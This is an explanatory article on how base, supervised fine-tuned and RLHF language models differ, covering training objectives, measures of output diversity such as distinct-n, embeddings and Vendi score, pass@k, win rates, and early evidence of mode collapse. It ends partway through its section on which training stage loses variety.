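# Base, supervised fine-tuned and RLHF language models compared: diversity, task skill and output quality

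## From base model to RLHF model: what each training stage does

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT train such a network in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of documents produces a *base model*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to reproduce example answers to prompts. A further stage uses judgements about which answers are better. Its classical form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that score highly on a second model fitted to human preferences. Everything after pretraining is called *post-training*. Training changes the network's internal numbers, and therefore the probabilities it assigns, but not its design.

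### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

The pieces of text, called *tokens*, are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and converts each one to an integer. Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, said in his talk *State of GPT* (2023) that a token is roughly three quarters of a word and that vocabularies typically contain 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it outputs 50,257 probabilities at every step.

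Generation then runs in a loop. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_n)$ the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ stands for its weights.

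Because the program draws tokens at random, one prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A setting called *temperature*, $T$, partly determines how much they differ. Before drawing, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, they keep those probabilities at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at $T = 2$ about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

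Temperature is applied after training and doesn't change the weights, so comparing two models at different temperatures mixes the effects of temperature and training on the variety of their answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, avoided this by drawing 16 answers per prompt from every model at $T = 0.6$. This meant running their base model below its recommended temperature of 1.0.

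### Pretraining

The data for pretraining are documents in bulk. GPT-3's training run covered 300 billion tokens. For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. The objective is to minimise the *cross-entropy* between the model's predictions and the text:

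$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training texts. Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, show that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the training text and the model. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If half of all documents continue a given opening one way and half another, the model achieves the lowest loss by splitting its probability evenly, because the loss takes no account of which continuation is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct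 Preference Optimization*, illustrate the problem by noting that a developer may want a model to represent a misconception that half of people hold, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

A base model continues the document that its prompt seems to begin. An instruction to write a poem about bread and cheese may lead to more instructions, because some documents are lists of instructions. A prompt that starts with "Here is a poem about bread and cheese" is more likely to lead to a poem. Users can also write a few questions with answers, then a final question without one (a *few-shot prompt*), and the base model will usually answer it. Karpathy thought this method could turn a base model into an assistant, but not very reliably.

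Some newer base models are trained on instruction data before SFT begins. Ettinger and colleagues followed Olmo 3's main pretraining run with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", which deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Because the Olmo 3 base model has already trained on questions followed by answers, the differences between it and its fine-tuned descendants may understate those that a model trained only on raw web text would show.

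### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the loss and swaps the data. In place of web documents come pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The standard example is InstructGPT, a series of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstration responses to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the rest.

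The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as their loss on held-out demonstrations got worse. Ouyang and colleagues still trained them for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. Predicting the exact words of a contractor's answer and writing an answer that people like are related goals, but after the first pass the models improved only at the second.

An SFT model answers questions in the format, length and tone of its demonstrations. It is a usable assistant, and some developers do no further training.

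### The reward model and reinforcement learning

RLHF has two steps. The first is to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

To get from comparisons to scores, the method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

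$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73 per cent and a gap of 2 to one of 88 per cent. Training picks the reward function $r_\phi$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

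with $y_w$ the preferred and $y_l$ the rejected answer. Since only differences count, the level of the scores is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The signal is noisy. Two of their contractors agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70 per cent of the time.

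The second step is reinforcement learning. It needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no human answers or labels. The model, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The usual algorithm in this period was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is troublesome to run in practice. The quantity to maximise is

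$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first part is the expected reward. The second is the *KL penalty*, whose weight is $\beta$. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$, so an answer that the trained model gives ten times as often as the SFT model did has $2.3\beta$ subtracted from its reward. The best model under this objective is the SFT model reweighted towards high-reward answers.

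According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety, because pure reward maximisation could lead the model to give a single high-reward answer to each prompt. OpenAI's final recipe added a third term, which continued training the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning to repair performance losses on public benchmarks. The name InstructGPT refers to this variant.

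SFT and RLHF differ most in where the answers come from. SFT trains the model to copy text that someone else wrote, and other answers become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. RLHF samples the model's own answers and scores them, so it can make a specific bad habit less likely even if no demonstration would contain it, and it can reinforce an answer better than any contractor wrote. It can also reinforce whatever the reward model scores too highly. Chaudhari and colleagues call SFT the "behaviourist" approach because it reproduces desirable behaviour without stating what makes it desirable. They contrast it with RLHF, which first infers the goal behind people's choices and then optimises for it.

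### One prompt through three models

OpenAI's post announcing InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), compares how models from the start and end of the training pipeline respond to the same prompt. The prompt asks for an explanation of the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained why in Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

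The example doesn't include output from an SFT model, so what follows is hypothetical. An SFT model would answer the request in the style of its demonstrations. If most of these were careful paragraphs for adults, it might well produce a tidy paragraph that mentions Apollo 11, the date and the names of the crew. In the RLHF stage, the model would generate several such answers, some simpler than others. If raters had tended to prefer the simple ones when the question mentioned a child, the reward model would score those higher and training would make them more frequent.

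Each of these outputs is a single sample from a distribution, and training changes how likely each output is. On another run, GPT-3 might have produced an explanation, and InstructGPT might have written a worse one.

### Karpathy's comparison of 2023

*State of GPT*, a talk Karpathy gave at Microsoft's Build conference on 23 May 2023, was an early and widely seen comparison of the three kinds of model. After describing the same training stages, he gave reasons for using RLHF. The first was that it works better. In OpenAI's experiments, people preferred the outputs of RLHF models to those of SFT models, and the outputs of SFT models to those of a base model with a well-chosen prompt. He said the field had not agreed on why, but guessed that comparisons make better use of human judgement than demonstrations do, because judging is easier than producing. For example, a contractor who cannot write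 a good haiku about paperclips can still pick the best of several.

He then listed a drawback on one slide, that "Finetuned models lose entropy", where *entropy* measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread over its options. An RLHF model might confidently produce very few variations, so a base model could be better at tasks that call for variety. In the talk itself, Karpathy (2023) said he still preferred a base model when he had examples of something and wanted more like them. He gave one a list of seven Pokémon names, and it produced a longer list of names that, as far as he could find, did not exist.

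The slides' advice to people who wanted to train their own model was that "SFT is achievable" and "RLHF is research territory". The public ranking of assistants shown in the talk was consistent with this. The top three (GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5) were RLHF models, and to the speaker's knowledge, all the others had stopped at SFT.

This is one well-placed practitioner's view from 2023, and some parts of it have better evidence than others. The preference ordering came from a controlled experiment, but the claim about entropy rested on an online forum post and a toy example. Karpathy also did not separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF. The slide's heading attributes the effect to fine-tuning in general, while its text refers to RLHF models. The practical advice is the most outdated part because the methods have changed.

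### DPO, RLVR and current pipelines

The same month, Rafailov and colleagues published *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. They started from the RLHF objective above and showed that its solution lets one write the reward in terms of the model itself, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels in any comparison. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the part that remains, the score that the model implicitly gives to answer $y$. Substituting it for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss gives

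$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO uses preference data, like RLHF, but the answers are fixed in advance, as in SFT, so the model generates nothing during training.

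*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but drops the human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. The reward is typically 1 if a program verifies that the final answer to a maths problem is correct or that code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

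According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the others in its group, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to estimate expected reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

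Current open pipelines apply these methods in sequence. Ettinger and colleagues train the Olmo 3 base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, once to produce a *Think* model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and once to produce an *Instruct* model that answers directly. A third line, *RL-Zero*, applies RLVR directly to the base model. *WildTrace* (October 2026) trains Olmo 3 models through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO, with groups of eight answers at temperature 1.0. The table compares the classical recipe, from Ouyang and colleagues, with that of the 7-billion-parameter Think model as Karouzos and colleagues describe it.

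| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 prompts with answers from contractors | about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models |
| Preferences | rankings on 33,000 prompts, used to fit a reward model | about 200,000 answer pairs, used for DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts; reward model; KL penalty | about 105,000 prompts; verifiable rewards; no KL penalty |

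By the definitions above, none of the Olmo 3 stages is classical RLHF. The examples the model imitates come from other models, and the last stage drops the term that kept the RLHF model near its starting point. The label RLVR is a little loose here, since Ettinger and colleagues also include prompts from areas such as general chat, where no program can check the answer. The Instruct model's SFT starts from the Think model's SFT weights, so comparing base with Instruct spans two rounds of SFT.

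Post-training has also grown. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its fine-tuning used under 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, and Karpathy estimated in 2023 that pretraining took 99 per cent of the computation. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The nine days include repeated runs, evaluations and crashes, so they overstate post-training's share of the computation, and pretraining still accounts for most of it. But the developers then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs because the model kept improving.

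Small projects can now use reinforcement learning too, at least where a program can check the answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes nanochat, Karpathy's minimal code for training a chat model, which follows SFT with an optional round of simplified GRPO on a set of school maths problems. The reward, computed in one line of code, is 1.0 if the extracted answer equals the correct one and 0.0 otherwise. This removes the reward model, and with it much of what made RLHF a research problem in 2023, but it doesn't work for tasks like writing a haiku, which have no single correct answer to compare against.

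## What diversity, skill and quality mean and how they are measured

Karpathy wrote on his slide that fine-tuned models "lose entropy". Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are, but someone who asks for ten story ideas cares about how much the ten finished answers differ. Skill and quality can also each mean more than one thing. Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in a hundred attempts, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does partly because they use the same name for different measurements.

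### Entropy and whole answers

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely.

Average entropy per token does not measure how much a model's outputs differ in meaning. Suppose a model opens a 100-token story with one of eight equally likely names, and the name determines the rest of the story. The average entropy is only 0.03 bits per token, but the model can tell eight different stories. Suppose another model writes a 100-token answer, choosing between two equally likely synonyms at 20 places. Its average entropy is 0.2 bits per token, nearly seven times as high, but the roughly one million different strings it can produce all mean the same thing.

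*Perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, is also a poor measure of diversity. Tevet and Berant (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that a model that picks every token uniformly at random is highly diverse but has an extremely high perplexity. Perplexity also describes only the model, while the variety a user gets depends on temperature and other decoding settings as well. Studies of diversity therefore usually sample whole answers and compare them with one another.

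### One prompt or many

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew $K = 16$ answers at temperature 1 to each of $N = 500$ prompts. If $D$ is any measure of how diverse a set of texts is and $O_i$ is the set of answers to prompt $i$, then

$$\text{per-input diversity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input diversity} = D\big(\{O_1[1], \ldots, O_N[1]\}\big)$$

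where $O_i[1]$ is the first answer to prompt $i$. Per-input diversity is what a user meets on pressing "regenerate". Across-input diversity is low if a model writes in much the same way whatever the question.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has no per-input diversity, but its answers to different prompts can still vary widely. A model that answers every prompt with a random line from one short list of proverbs has some per-input diversity but draws on the same few answers across all prompts. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) notes that high diversity for each prompt doesn't guarantee diversity over a whole test set. Across-input diversity also depends on how varied the prompts are, so it is only useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

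### Wording, meaning and viewpoint

Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write sets of replies to questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" In one set, all five replies meant that nothing had happened, including "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Another set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" Both sets vary in form, or how the replies are worded, but only the second varies in content.

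Diversity of viewpoint is separate from diversity of wording or meaning. Two answers about banning cars from a city centre can discuss the same shops, buses and air quality but reach opposite conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues found that in the Olmo 3 Think models, wording became more varied and meaning less varied, but the final model's answers on contested topics still contradicted one another. They could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

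### Four measures of diversity

The simplest measure of diversity, *distinct-n*, is the number of different *n-grams* (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more words, so they score lower. Psycholinguists had the same problem when they applied this ratio to children's speech, because children who talked more scored lower.

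Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of different tokens that one would expect if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N_{\text{distinct}}}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, $C$ is the total number of tokens, and EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct. Across ten dialogue systems, EAD's rank correlation with human ratings of diversity was 0.62 on one dataset, compared with 0.42 for the plain ratio. The difference was smaller on another dataset, where the correlations were 0.65 and 0.62.

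The correction has little effect on small sets. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the expected count for 800 tokens is about 790, so EAD is almost the same as the plain ratio. The correction matters much more at 100,000 tokens, where the expected count is about 29,400. Real text starts repeating "the" and "of" well before 800 tokens, so some of the length penalty probably remains when researchers compare a few short answers.

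Sentence-embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places texts with related meanings in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The diversity of $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_K$ is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

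$$D_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both used Sentence-BERT, a family of embedding models, so this measure often appears as "SBERT".

Researchers measure logical disagreement with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) proposes scoring a contradiction as 1, a neutral pair as 0 and an entailment as −1. "The ban would save the shops" and "The ban would ruin the shops" may have similar embeddings but should score 1. The measure suits arguments better than fiction, because two stories about unrelated people are neutral and score 0. Kirk and colleagues compared individual sentences rather than whole answers, to stay closer to the NLI model's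 training data.

The *Vendi score*, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. The idea comes from ecology, where the same calculation gives an effective number of species. One writes the similarity of every pair of $n$ answers into an $n \times n$ matrix $\mathbf{K}$, with ones on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\mathbf{K}/n$. These are never negative and sum to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities, compute their entropy and take the exponential:

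$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The user chooses the similarity function. In language-model studies it is often the cosine similarity of embeddings.

### A worked example with four answers

Take four answers, and let two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they aren't.

| Answers | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
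|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.25 four times | 4 | 1 |

Four answers make six pairs. In the set A, A, B, B, four of the pairs differ, so the mean distance is 0.67, and the Vendi score is 2 because the two answers are equally common. In the set A, A, A, B, only three pairs differ, so the mean distance is 0.5, and the Vendi score drops to 1.75 because B appears only once.

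If the number of equally common answers goes from two to four to eight, the Vendi score doubles each time, while the mean distance in a large sample rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. Mean distance also changes with the number of samples. Fifty As and fifty Bs have a mean distance of 0.51, but their Vendi score is still 2.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score by adding a setting, called the *order*, that controls how much rare items count. At infinite order, the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the score for A, A, A, B falls to 1.33. At an order close to zero, that score rises to almost 2. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

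Real answers to the same prompt never have a similarity of 0, because they share a topic and a language. If 16 answers contain 16 different ideas but every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7, which the next comparison shows is realistic, the Vendi score is only about 3.9.

### Testing the measures against people and baselines

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which argued that language models converge on a narrow range of answers. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 between two answers as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time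 as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

Tevet and Berant tested several diversity measures in two ways. In one test they varied the temperature of a language model. In the other, crowd workers either wrote five replies with different content or rephrased one reply five times. For completions of three-word prompts, distinct-n had a rank correlation of 0.91 with temperature but only 0.33 with variety of content. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.68 for Sentence-BERT distance, and 0.79 and 0.78 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes form. The temperature test used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, so that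 conclusion may not carry over to them. The finding that n-gram measures such as distinct-n are poor at detecting variety of content should carry over, because people wrote the texts in the content test.

Language models can also rate diversity. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), their ratings were 80.6 per cent accurate when checked against expert annotators. Schaeffer and colleagues are wary of this method because model judges give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, and their ratings change with the wording of the request.

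### What embedding similarity leaves out

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed check of embeddings by comparing them with 24 other measures of wording, grammar, layout and style. They also collected human ratings of 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. Three people rated each pair for overall similarity, and in a later round for similarity of meaning and of form.

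Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. A measure that uses the same embedding model but matches the two answers sentence by sentence reached 0.606, and BLEU, which counts shared n-grams, reached 0.538. Embedding similarity's correlation with the ratings of form was 0.140 and not statistically significant. Ratings of form correlated more strongly with visible features, such as whether both answers used lists (0.590) and how long they were (0.412). One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. The sample is small, and Qiu and colleagues had edited some pairs to vary the form while keeping the meaning, which may partly explain the weak correlation between embedding similarity and form.

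They then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 answers per model and prompt, using the ratio

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

$D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between one model's answers to a prompt, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between different models' answers to it, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers drawn from all prompts and models. $N$ is 1 if answers from two different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model. $N$ was 0.905 when distance was measured with embeddings, 0.341 with BLEU, and about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close an answer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words".

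That contrast is partly due to the ratio. Random pairs mostly answer different questions, so their embeddings lie far apart (0.895), which pushes $N$ towards 1. The raw distance between answers from different models was 74 per cent greater than between answers from the same model when measured by embeddings, but only 12 per cent greater when measured by BLEU.

The changes over time don't depend on the ratio. Among 15 open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026, the distance between answers from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while the distance between answers from different models rose on 14 of 21. Models moved 10.0 per cent closer together when measured with embeddings, but 9.6 per cent further apart when measured with sentence-by-sentence matching. Model sizes and architectures also changed over those years, so the trend can't be attributed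 to post-training.

A comparison of the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 pipelines at matching stages found that the embedding distance between their models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the models grew less alike in their use of headings and in how they opened and closed their answers, which embedding distance alone would not have shown.

### Skill: one attempt, many attempts and a vote

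For tasks with checkable answers, *pass@1* is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. In practice $p$ is unknown. Researchers can draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain at least one of them, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With two correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 45 per cent.

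In a hypothetical test of two problems, a base model solves each 10 per cent of the time, while a tuned model solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 50% |

The tuned model is far better for a user who takes one sample, but the base model is better with seven or more because the tuned model can never exceed 50 per cent.

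A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the $k$. Unit tests make this realistic for code, but a student with seven conflicting answers to a maths problem gains nothing without a way to tell which is correct. Lucky guesses also raise the score when there are few possible answers. For example, random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options has a pass@16 of 99 per cent.

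*Majority voting* samples $k$ answers and picks the most frequent one, so it needs no checker. The tuned model in the example would still score about 50 per cent. The base model's score depends on how often each wrong answer comes up. Given enough samples, voting picks the correct answer if every wrong answer comes up less than 10 per cent of the time, but if one wrong answer comes up 30 per cent of the time, voting picks that instead. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it can't be used for essays.

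Karouzos and colleagues report a real case that resembles the start of the table. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56 per cent of attempts, and the Think model, trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, was right on 93 per cent. With 16 attempts per problem, all the models they tested solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the gap on single attempts as a difference in reliability, not in underlying ability.

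### Quality: preference is not correctness

For the many tasks whose answers a program cannot check, researchers usually report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt and two answers and asked which was better. They compared a model's answer with either an answer from another of their own models or a reference answer, written by a person for summaries and by an older OpenAI model for instructions. They used GPT-4 because human judgements are expensive, hard to gather and often noisy, and they checked that its choices were a good proxy for human ones.

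A win rate depends on the opponent, so a model that wins 90 per cent of comparisons with a poor model may still write worse than one that wins 50 per cent against an excellent model. A win also doesn't mean that the answer is correct. A judge might prefer a clear, friendly explanation with a mistake in its last line to a bare but correct number, and human and model judges both have biases that make such results more likely. Karouzos and colleagues separated correctness from judged quality by checking answers automatically on maths, code and format-following tasks and using a model judge for tasks such as summaries and stories.

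### Cases that trip up the measures

Gibberish is diverse. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, observe that random tokens are maximally diverse and useless, and propose counting only variety among acceptable answers. They tested this mainly on 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something, and two programs count as the same if they return the same outputs. Their simplest score is

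$$\text{Div}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{K}$$

Sixteen crashing programs therefore score 0, however different their code. A pairwise version of the score is less strict, because it gives a working program and a crashing one a distance of 1. If eight of 16 programs crash and the other eight all do the same thing, the pairwise score is 0.53, although the set contains only one distinct working solution and $\text{Div}_{\text{fixed}}$ is 0.06. For stories, Shypula and colleagues multiply the distance between two texts by the quality of each, so a text with zero quality adds nothing.

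In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, human raters made the opposite mistake and rated varied but badly written sets as low in diversity. In the main study, raters judged quality first and were then told to ignore it when rating diversity.

Length also distorts scores in ways that EAD does not address. In translation, *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that automatic quality scores are biased by length, and that giving the scorer a reference translation reduces the bias but does not remove it. Longer answers can also contain several ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The effective number of comparisons, calculated like the ecologists' number of species, was 6.23 across all 750 answers, but 132 of those answers offered several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only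 one, the effective number was 1.86, and 85 per cent compared time to a river.

Answers to some questions, such as "What is 17 times 24?", should vary little, so a model that stops making arithmetic mistakes will lose diversity on any of these measures. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. The difference between the two figures is the variety that comes from errors, while a drop among the correct answers means that the model has fewer ways of answering correctly.

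Nobody knows how much answers to an open-ended prompt should vary, so the natural comparison is with how much people's answers differ. People also use stock phrases, for instance when they complete "as busy as a", and writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

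## At which training stage variety is lost

Karpathy's slide attributed the loss of entropy to fine-tuning in general. Others blamed RLHF specifically, and this became the common explanation, though later experiments only partly support it. RLHF does reduce variety much more than SFT, at least in summarisation. But the Allen Institute releases Olmo 3 checkpoints from each training stage, and these show a large loss of variety at SFT, before any preference data is used.

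### How RLHF got the blame

In 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a forum post titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*. It described the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that could follow instructions, and compared it with davinci, a base model. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer. The model often gave a single token a probability above 99 per cent.

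Requests for random numbers showed the same thing more clearly. For an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002 favoured other numbers, usually giving its top choice a probability between 10 and 70 per cent. Even when the prompt described the roll of a fair die, it favoured the highest number. But it could still spread its guesses. When janus made the prompt look like a Python session, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci.

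Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but until then they were still leading to the same conclusion. janus also rewrote parts of an answer by hand and let the model continue from there. After one fairly drastic edit, text-davinci-002 still ended with exactly the same sentence as before.

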